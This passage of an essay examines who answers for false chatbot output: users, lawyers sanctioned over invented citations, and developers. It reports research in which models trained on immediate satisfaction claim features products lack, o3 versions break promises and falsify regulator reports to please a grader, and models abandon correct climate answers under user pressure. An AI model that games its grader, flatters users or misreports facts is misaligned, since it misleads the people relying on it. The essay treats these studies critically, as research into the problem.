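Neither reason applies to the person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. She cares a great deal whether the answer is true, and she isn't trying to convince anyone. She is the one harmed if it is wrong, so the argument doesn't identify a bullshitter in her case. But if she then tells her father, who takes the same medicines, that the combination is safe, she owes him some care about what she passes on, and he could fairly ask how she knows.

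So the argument shows only that some users are bullshitters. Hicks and his co-authors make it seem more general by inferring users' indifference to the truth from their choice of tool.

### Botshit

In *Beware of botshit*, management researchers Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) call false chatbot output "botshit" once a person uses it uncritically, whatever that person's attitude to truth. Until somebody uses the output, it is only a hallucination. Their example of botshit is an employee who writes a report with untrue content from a chatbot and presents it to others.

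Botshit and bullshit overlap, but either can occur without the other. The consultant's figure is bullshit whether or not it is correct, but it is botshit only if it is wrong. Aarons's brief is botshit even if he believed every word. The term "botshit" is therefore useful when a reader can show that a text is false and that nobody checked it, but can't show what the user was thinking.

Hannigan and colleagues also suggest why people pass on such text. Research on ordinary bullshit has found that people produce more of it when others expect them to have an opinion and when they think no one will challenge them. A chatbot makes that expectation easy to meet because it gives them something to say within seconds. These pressures explain the behavior but don't excuse it, though a manager who demands an answer by noon from someone who cannot know it shares some of the blame.

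The key word in the definition, "uncritically", is vague. A person who reads a chatbot's draft attentively, finds it plausible and uses it has been a little critical, but may still have missed every false statement in it. We need some idea of how much checking is enough.

### Experiments on delegated cheating

Users may also behave worse because a machine does part of the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), with a task behavioural scientists often use to measure cheating. In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

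The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four ways of reporting. The table shows roughly how many were honest.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: accurate, sometimes too high, or always six | 50% |
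| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study with 801 people let participants in the three delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more when they could get a false report without spelling it out. Someone who writes rules for the machine has to state the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never mentions a false number and can tell himself that he only set a goal. The researchers call this plausible deniability. It doesn't explain all the cheating, because honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, perhaps because planning a lie is easier than telling it. The researchers hadn't expected that drop.

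The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people set out to cheat. Six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating, and someone who left it near the middle may have seen this as a compromise rather than a lie. However, the result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured the size of the false reports instead of sorting people into groups.

Turning the dial to "maximize profit" is closer to bullshitting than to lying. The participant asks for whatever reports will pay best and leaves it to the machine whether they match the die rolls, instead of replacing a true number with a false one himself. He is still responsible for the result, because he knew what sort of report would pay best, even if he did not know which numbers the machine would produce.

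The results are less alarming when people type requests, as they do with chatbots. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the result for rules, while independent raters put the share at 40%. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax, paid to the Red Cross, on participants' earnings. On average, participants intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

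The bigger difference was in how often the assistants complied. Across the two tasks, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, a human assistant who refuses to write something false gives the person in charge a chance to think again, and a user loses that by delegating to a machine.

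The experiments are limited evidence about misleading text. The stakes were a few cents, and participants in the die task knew the truth, whereas the student with the essay did not know which of her references were false. The experiments show that letting people instruct a machine vaguely can make dishonesty easier, but not that most people who ask a chatbot for help are dishonest.

### What users ask for

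A police officer in a recent assault case uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother involved to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected people. He wanted "the highest sentence" and a text that would "make a judge or reader weep", according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place, but the judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The force removed the officer from frontline duty.

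The prompt is unusually good evidence of how the text came about. Readers can rarely tell whether a writer cares about truth, but this officer wrote down that he wanted to influence the judge. He supplied a real transcript, so much of the statement may have been accurate, but that does not clear him, because bullshit can be true. He also attributed words to a woman that were not her own, when the court was supposed to hear her account.

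In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that writing a prompt is a moral act because it affects which claims and whose perspectives appear in the text. Someone who asks a chatbot to "demonstrate" that a treatment works has chosen the conclusion before seeing any evidence. If they then present the answer as an objective review, they mislead readers about how they reached it, even if each sentence is correct. A better prompt would ask for the strongest evidence on each side and where experts disagree.

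They contrast two ways of using a language model. In one, the user asks a question and treats the model as the authority. In the other, the user provides the evidence or has the tool retrieve it from sources that she can open. For example, a doctor might give a chatbot the current findings on a drug and ask it to explain them in words that patients understand. The second way is safer because somebody can compare the text with the evidence. From it they develop five principles:

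- Leave room for the possibility that your own assumptions are wrong.
- Ask the tool to separate what is established from what is uncertain or disputed.
- Ask what each claim is based on, and look at the original sources.
- Don't use a prompt to create false authority. Telling a chatbot to "act as a cardiologist" may change its answer, but does not make it a reliable cardiologist.
- Use the tool for tasks it is suited to, and leave the final checks and important decisions to people.

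This is mostly good advice, but Germani and Spitale go too far when they say that a user who gets a chatbot to confirm what he already believes, and presents the result as objective analysis, is engaged in deception "whether or not they consciously intend it". Somebody who sincerely thinks he has asked a fair question may be biased and careless, but that is different from deceiving people. Calling both deception hides the difference between him and the officer, who knew what effect he wanted.

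Even with a good prompt, a user can ask for real references and get invented ones. A careful prompt shows that she cared about the truth when she asked, but she still has to check what she got.

### The duty to check

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the citations a tool produces are invented. The true rate varies with the tool and the subject. Each citation then has a 97% chance of being real, but the chance that all twenty citations in a lawyer's brief are real is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The brief therefore has about a 46% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

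If a share p of citations is invented, the chance that a text with n citations contains at least one invented citation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives some results.

| Share invented | 5 citations | 20 citations | 50 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

The formula assumes that every citation has the same chance of being invented, independent of the others. But invented citations probably come in clusters, because a tool that has little information about an obscure subject may invent several at once. At the same average rate, fewer briefs would then contain invented citations, but those that did would contain more.

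Checking a few citations at random does not help much. If one of the twenty is invented and the lawyer checks five, she has a one-in-four chance of finding it. She would do better to start with the citations that matter most to her argument and any that support it suspiciously well.

The lawyer is also usually the best person to check. Anyone who skips the check passes the work on to people who didn't agree to do it. Checking twenty citations at five minutes each would take the lawyer an hour and forty minutes, and if she doesn't do it, the opposing lawyers and the judge may each have to spend that time. Similarly, one person at a company can check a report once before it goes to two hundred customers. Otherwise, each customer is left to wonder whether to believe it.

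Confirming that a source exists isn't enough, because a real source may not support the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for some legal research tools that look up cases before they answer. Those rates aren't comparable with the illustrative 3%, because a tool can also hallucinate by misdescribing a real case.

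A California appeals court addressed this point in July 2026, in a decision that the law professor Eugene Volokh excerpted for Reason. A lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had, and some were fictitious. The court held that the plan would have been wrong even without the misunderstanding, because a lawyer must personally read the decisions he relies on. It added that he should have been suspicious because the quotations said exactly what he wanted to argue, yet he had not found them when he researched the same issue earlier. He had to pay $1,500.

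Hannigan and colleagues suggest deciding how much care an answer needs by asking how much its accuracy matters and how easy it is to check. If accuracy matters and checking is easy, somebody should check every answer before using it, as a trained banker should approve a loan decision that a chatbot has prepared. If accuracy matters but checking is hard, as with a large investment in a new industry, the user should look for other evidence and avoid committing too early. If accuracy matters little, the user can take ideas from the answer or leave simple work largely to the chatbot.

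I would add a question that their framework leaves in the background, namely whether anyone else will rely on the text.

A person who guesses a film's running time wrong inconveniences only herself, but a cinema that prints that guess in its programme misleads everyone who plans an evening around it.

### How courts treat lawyers

Courts have dealt with careless users more often than any other institution has. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases for *Mata*. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had made false statements to the court and engaged in "conscious avoidance".

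Conscious avoidance means deliberately not finding out what one suspects, and it removes the excuse of ignorance. A lawyer who doesn't look up a case because he is afraid it doesn't exist can't plead that he didn't know. He also resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, since he has made sure that he won't have to take the truth into account.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions from around the world. It contained about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States, where 587 involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves.

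These numbers do not measure how often AI tools mislead their users, because nobody knows how many people used AI for a court filing without trouble. In some entries the judge only gave a warning, and by Vaquill's count just 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Among those with a dollar amount, the median was $3,000.

Recent decisions show that judges care about what a lawyer does after someone finds the error. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. He was answerable for the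 brief as one of the lawyers behind it, and he seems to have avoided the penalty by accepting this.

Another Delaware lawyer handled his correction badly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the state's Court of Chancery decided in November 2026, he removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). Removing the marks made the text harder to catch but no more accurate. A person who cared whether the statements were true would have corrected them first.

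Penalties can be much higher. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court vouches for it, which makes these cases easy to decide. The judges could start from the signature, without having to decide whether ChatGPT can assert anything or who composed the false sentences. But lawyers have training, access to the sources and a special duty to be honest with the court, so the cases don't show that everyone who uses a chatbot has an equally strict duty.

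### Authorship rules

Scientific publishing takes a similar position in its rules on authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

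The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before or without publishing them in a journal, adopted a similar policy the same year. Each author takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were produced, including any incorrect references from an AI tool. Authors must also report significant use of such tools and may not list one as a co-author.

These rules use "author" differently from Goffman, whose definition a chatbot might meet. The journals also require an author to be able to answer for the words. The rules are therefore consistent with a chatbot having written most of a paper, and require only that a person answer for it.

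It is harder to say whether each of forty co-authors should answer for one invented reference. Full responsibility makes more sense as a duty to answer for the paper than as a measure of blame. A statistician who contributed a single calculation may never have seen the bibliography. It seems fair to expect her to help correct the paper, but unfair to blame her as much as the colleague who pasted in the list.

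### Whether the duty asks too much

People often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the answer and can't easily find it. If they could check everything it told them, they would hardly need it. Most of us also repeat what we have read in newspapers and heard from friends without checking it, and nobody calls us irresponsible. A duty to verify every sentence from a chatbot would be much stricter than what we normally expect of people, and it would mainly burden those with little time, money or education.

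The 885 Americans who represented themselves show why this objection is serious. Many presumably could not afford a lawyer, and a chatbot may have been their only help. Still, the objection applies to some checks more than others. People without legal training can usually search for a case by name to see whether it exists, but they may be unable to tell whether it supports their argument or whether a later decision overruled it. It is reasonable to expect them to do the search, and to expect the legal judgement only from a lawyer.

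Users who can't check a claim can leave it out or say where it came from. The student could have taken ten seconds to write "ChatGPT suggested these books, and I have not looked them up". She would have got a worse mark, but she would not have misled her teacher. Almost anyone can provide such a disclosure, and it lets readers decide how far to rely on the text. But it does not make the text true, and it is no substitute for checking when lives or prison sentences are at stake.

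Germani and Spitale offer a similar answer. They think people without expertise can still prompt responsibly, for example by asking for original sources and for the best arguments on each side. They admit that these users may be unable to tell whether the precautions worked, and conclude that more of the burden then shifts to the design of the tool. Companies' terms of use often require users to check the output, but this requirement doesn't make users able to do so.

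Checking citations becomes harder to sustain as tools improve. If a tool invents one citation in a thousand, a person will on average look up a thousand before she finds an invented one, and few people stay attentive for that long. In a school essay with five references, the risk of an invented citation is only about half a percent, so it would be excessive to insist that she check them all. It would be reasonable to require this for a murder appeal, where each check takes minutes and one invented citation could affect whether a man spends his life in prison.

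The duty is weakest for users who are the only readers of the chatbot's answer. The woman with the two medicines would be wise to ask a pharmacist, but if she doesn't, she wrongs nobody else. She asked a plain question and believed a confident answer, and other people had decided how the chatbot would respond to questions like hers.

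## What the developer answers for

The people who decide how a chatbot responds to questions about medicines mostly work for its developer. In an April 2023 Undark article, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued that these people also supply the intention that bullshit seems to require. On their account, an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people without care for truth and logic. If ChatGPT writes that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, it is working as designed, because its developers built it to give plausible replies and to guess when its training data doesn't cover a question.

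Like Frankfurt, this view treats indifference as something in a person, so nobody has to decide whether a program can have attitudes. But whether a text is bullshit then depends on what happened inside a company, which readers can rarely find out. Bergstrom and Ogbunu also set a very high standard by expecting designers to take care to "maximize" truth. A developer who left out some detail to make medical answers readable would fall short of it, and it would be harsh to call those answers bullshit. Reasonable care seems a fairer standard, although it requires deciding how much care is reasonable.

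In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reject this view and treat the model itself as the agent. They define a model's effective intent as the outcomes its output favours, and its effective belief as how it represents the facts internally. They argue that a model with both can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

This disagreement matters less for the developer's responsibility than one might expect. Suppose a shop pays its sales staff a bonus that depends only on how pleased customers look when they leave, and the staff start promising features that the televisions don't have. The staff are bullshitting, but the manager who designed the bonus is also partly responsible, especially if he has seen how many televisions are returned. A developer is in a similar position if its model is an agent, and if the model isn't one, the developer can't share the blame with it.

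### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles this shop. A simulated customer looks for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sees only the prices of three options. A language model acts as the assistant and has a list of each product's features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios. In one, the cheapest product had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in the third the list left this unspecified. They varied the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it was suitable.

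Researchers compared two of Meta's models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. A separate language model then classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's list showed | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
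| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Before the training, Llama-3-8b rarely recommended a product for a feature that its own list ruled out. Afterwards it did so about two-thirds of the time. A claim about an unspecified feature could turn out to be true, but the assistant had no basis for it, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

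Liang and colleagues checked whether the training had damaged the model's grasp of the product lists. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. After RLHF, the model often asserted that a product had a feature even when its belief was low. The researchers also measured how closely the claims followed the product lists, using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. This statistic fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They concluded that the model still had the information about the products, but that its answers depended on it less.

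The satisfaction ratings gave no hint of this. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top mark.

Liang and colleagues also counted four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts say"), unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). All four became more common after RLHF, and paltering became more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. With the other three forms held constant, paltering lowered the score by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards.

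These counts are less certain than the findings about false claims. People hardly agreed with one another when the researchers asked them to identify the four forms, whereas anyone can check a claim about 8K resolution against the product list.

A few lines of instructions, which the deployer often writes, can also increase bullshit without any retraining. In another test, the researchers told commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests. All four forms of bullshit increased, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in these two models. Even an ordinary sales role could lead to paltering. When GPT-4o-mini had to sell a used car with engine misfires, it mentioned them but added that they might be easy to fix for someone handy with cars.

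The shopping experiment shows what rewarding immediate satisfaction can do when little else counters it, but its 84.5% figure is not an estimate for any current product. The experiment used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which were small models even when Meta released them in 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The "human" feedback came from another language model playing the customer. Commercial developers also combine many rewards, including some for correct answers.

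### Changing when the customer gives the rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, covers what a developer can do in more detail. It compares the training behind the shopping experiment with an alternative. In the usual version, the simulated customer rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. In the alternative, the customer chose a product and learned from a simulation whether it met the requirement before giving a rating.

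Under immediate ratings, satisfaction went up while the customers' purchases got worse. The average score for Llama-2-7b eventually fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Under delayed ratings, satisfaction and purchases both improved. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The model trained on immediate ratings generated the false claim that two of them did, while the one trained on delayed ratings gave the correct answer.

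A customer who rates the assistant immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends partly on what the assistant has claimed, so exaggeration raises the rating. But exaggeration doesn't change what the simulation shows about the television, so it raises the rating much less once the customer has seen the result. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work, as long as its errors don't depend on the assistant's claims.

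Liang and colleagues also tested the models on real people, who made better purchases with the model trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied with it. This is only one study of a simple shopping task, and the consequences of acting on medical advice would be harder to simulate. But it suggests that pleasing people and telling them the truth conflict less when the developer asks for the rating later.

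### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference to truth directly, Liang and colleagues proposed the Bullshit Index in *Machine Bullshit*. It compares a model's beliefs, in the sense of the probabilities described above, with its explicit claims over a set of statements. If p is the belief that a statement is true and y is 1 when the model claims it is true and 0 when it claims it is false, then

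Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they have little to do with them.

If a model assigns beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to four statements and claims that the first two are true and the others false, its average belief is 0.85 for the "true" claims and 0.25 for the "false" ones. The correlation is the difference of 0.6 divided by the standard deviation of the beliefs, about 0.304, and multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of "true" claims. Here q is 0.5, so the last factor is also 0.5 and the correlation is about 0.99. The table shows this case and three others.

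| Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

The third row describes a consistent liar. Its index is low because, as Frankfurt pointed out, a liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do. The sign of the correlation distinguishes the two. A model that faithfully reports mistaken beliefs also has a low index, as it should, because its errors are honest.

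The last row is more troublesome. A model that affirms everything never answers "false", so the correlation is undefined. Yet a sales assistant that says yes to every question, whatever is on its list, is a very clear case of indifference to truth. RLHF pushed the models in the shopping experiment toward this behavior, so the index could fail where a developer most needs it.

The index can also miss exaggeration. Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.45, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, and claims that the first two statements are true and the others false. Its index is again 0.01, although it has affirmed two statements that it rates as more likely false than true. The index measures whether claims rise and fall with beliefs, not whether the beliefs are high enough to justify the claims.

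In the shopping scenarios, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini an institution to serve, visible bullshit increased but the index did not change significantly. This result is weak evidence because the correlations and index values they report for that comparison do not fit their own formula.

Readers can't calculate the index for a text in front of them, because it requires many claims and access to the model's probabilities. A developer has both and can compare a new version's index with the previous version's before releasing it.

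### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can also encourage false claims while trying to make a model more accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the way the industry scores its models causes this.

Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, so a model can learn them only by encountering them. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no errors. In one test, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

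This result does not mean that a finished product must make things up. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a developer could build a system that answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would be much less useful than ChatGPT, but it would never invent a fact such as someone's birthday. Developers can use later training to make a model behave somewhat more like this.

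Most tests give developers little reason to train models to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose that each question include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

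If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its average score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it will earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One that is 60% sure would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and does better to decline.

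Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the second model ranks higher, 76 to 70, although it has made 24 false claims and the first has made none. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the first model still scores 70, but the second drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

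Something similar happens with current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that the company relaunched in October 2026, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. The published scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table compares the two models under different penalties.

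| | No penalty | One point per wrong answer | Three points per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has more knowledge, but when it can't answer a question correctly, it is much more likely to give a false answer than to admit ignorance. It gave false answers in about 69% of such cases, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both Google models. These percentages do not apply to everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions from its test that had become too easy for current models. But the differences between models are so large that the amount of guessing can hardly be a fixed feature of the technology.

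Which model is better may depend on the user. A novelist looking for ideas might prefer the one that gives more correct answers and put up with its errors, while the woman with the two medicines would probably be better off with one that declines to answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that the same model can answer more or less readily depending on the setting.

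### Models that please their grader

When developers train a model on answers that a computer can check, an automatic grader replaces the human rater. This should improve accuracy, but the model may learn to satisfy the grader without learning to do what the developer wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research.

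A model that does whatever the grader rewards and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers took several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. For others, the documents reversed these preferences.

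In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. There was a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

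The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader, and it was not dishonest in general. This is close to how Frankfurt's bullshitter treats truth, which matters to him when it helps him get what he wants. A good grader could also make such a model very reliable on the tasks the grader covers. Whoever designed the grader bears more responsibility as the model's behaviour depends more on it.

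Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The versions they tested had not had safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 behaves. But similar signs have appeared elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found internal traces of attention to grading in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading in those episodes.

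### From causing indifference to being to blame for it

The experiments make it plausible that developers' choices can make a model less sensitive to truth. This is not enough to show that a developer is to blame, because developers also cause many accurate answers, and nobody knows how to build a useful general chatbot that never makes a false claim.

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. The comparison between immediate and delayed ratings is good evidence of control, because the researchers started with the same model and scenarios and got very different results by changing when the customer gave the rating. A commercial developer has many more such choices. It writes the instructions for its raters and decides whether they have time to check facts, how heavily to penalize wrong answers, and which version to release.

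The developer is responsible for a model's confident tone even if the model picked it up from raters who prefer confident answers. The developer hired those raters and told them what to look for.

Developers now have a harder time denying that they knew their models would make up facts. In November 2023, Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models that predict text well should be expected to make up some facts even under ideal conditions, and gave references to non-existent articles as an example. By 2025, OpenAI's own researchers had publicly explained how common tests reward guessing. Developers who release a chatbot now could not be surprised by any of this, though some of it could have surprised developers in 2022.

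Someone can be to blame for a risk without knowing whom it will harm, so the fact that OpenAI did not know about the student's essay or her five references does not by itself clear it of blame. If a company knows that 2% of its smoke alarms won't sound in a fire, it can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't know which houses they are in.

The smoke alarms also show why control and knowledge aren't enough for blame. If there is no better affordable alarm and the company is open about the 2%, selling the alarms may help its customers. The company would be to blame if it could have fixed the fault cheaply and didn't bother. Similarly, whether a developer is to blame for false claims depends on how much money and effort it would have taken to prevent them, and on what users would have lost as a result.

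The drawbacks depend on the method. Delayed ratings don't seem to have left customers in the shopping study worse off, since they were more satisfied and made better purchases. A developer who knew of such a method, could afford it and still rewarded immediate satisfaction would have little excuse. Declining to answer more often does have a drawback, because some of the guesses would have been right. If Claude Fable 5.1's developer accepted more errors in exchange for more correct answers, that might be reasonable for many purposes, although it seems less reasonable for questions about medicines.

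A developer can be to blame without being a bullshitter. A company is indifferent to truth if it rewards its model for satisfying users, never checks whether the answers are true, and releases each new version as soon as the ratings go up. Such a company fits Bergstrom and Ogbunu's description well. If it did check, found that false claims had tripled, and released the model anyway, it would know the truth but would still have given truth a lower priority. A company that tested thoroughly but overlooked a problem has made something like an honest error, for which it may deserve some blame or none.

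It is still a stretch to call the indifferent company a bullshitter in the same sense as Frankfurt's orator, because he speaks to the crowd himself and the company only built the machine that produces the statements. But users can reasonably blame the company for how it trained that machine.

### The defence that developers train for accuracy

Developers can reply that they are not indifferent, because they work hard to make their models accurate. There is good evidence for this. Kalai and colleagues report that later training, including RLHF, has reduced some kinds of false output, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the shopping experiment does not show that RLHF always makes models worse. Test results have also improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40 on its knowledge test in June, and by October Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 46 on a harder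 version.

Training can reward truth, as it does when raters check facts or a program marks answers in mathematics. This refutes the most sweeping accusation, made in *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), that RLHF makes indifference to truth part of a model's structure because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encode truth. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter" and gives the example of a model that tells a customer when a parcel will arrive although it has no access to shipping data. The phrase makes it sound as if nobody chose the rewards, but people at the company did.

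DeVilling makes a better point about tone. If a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 15 times without any warning. The developer can't defend this by pointing out that the model's confidence was accurate, because the developer had information about how uncertain the answers were and let the model leave it out.

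Training for accuracy can even increase guessing if the developer counts only correct answers. A company that tries to climb a ranking scored this way wants more right answers, but it also teaches its model to present guesses as fact. This is closer to carelessness than to indifference in Frankfurt's sense, because the company cares whether the answers are true but cares too little about what happens when they aren't. After 2025, the company is also being careless about a problem that the industry's own researchers had described.

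A model can also give an accurate answer and then switch to a wrong one when a user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The models first answered correctly, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Training for accuracy on single questions apparently did not prepare them for a user who disagrees. A developer could test for this too, by having simulated users insist on something false.

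Companies presumably want accurate models because customers pay for them, but Cova's example of the scientist who wants a Nobel Prize suggests that someone can have a selfish reason to care about truth and still care about it. The motive matters most when truth and user satisfaction conflict. If a new version of a model pleases users more but misleads them more often, a company that wants accuracy only for the sake of sales has little reason to hold it back, at least until customers notice.

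Outsiders rarely see such decisions, but the decisions leave records. A company's pre-release test results, and what it did after reading them, would be better evidence than its public statements of whether it was indifferent, careless or neither. Such records would serve the same purpose as the police officer's prompt, which showed what he wanted from the victim statement.

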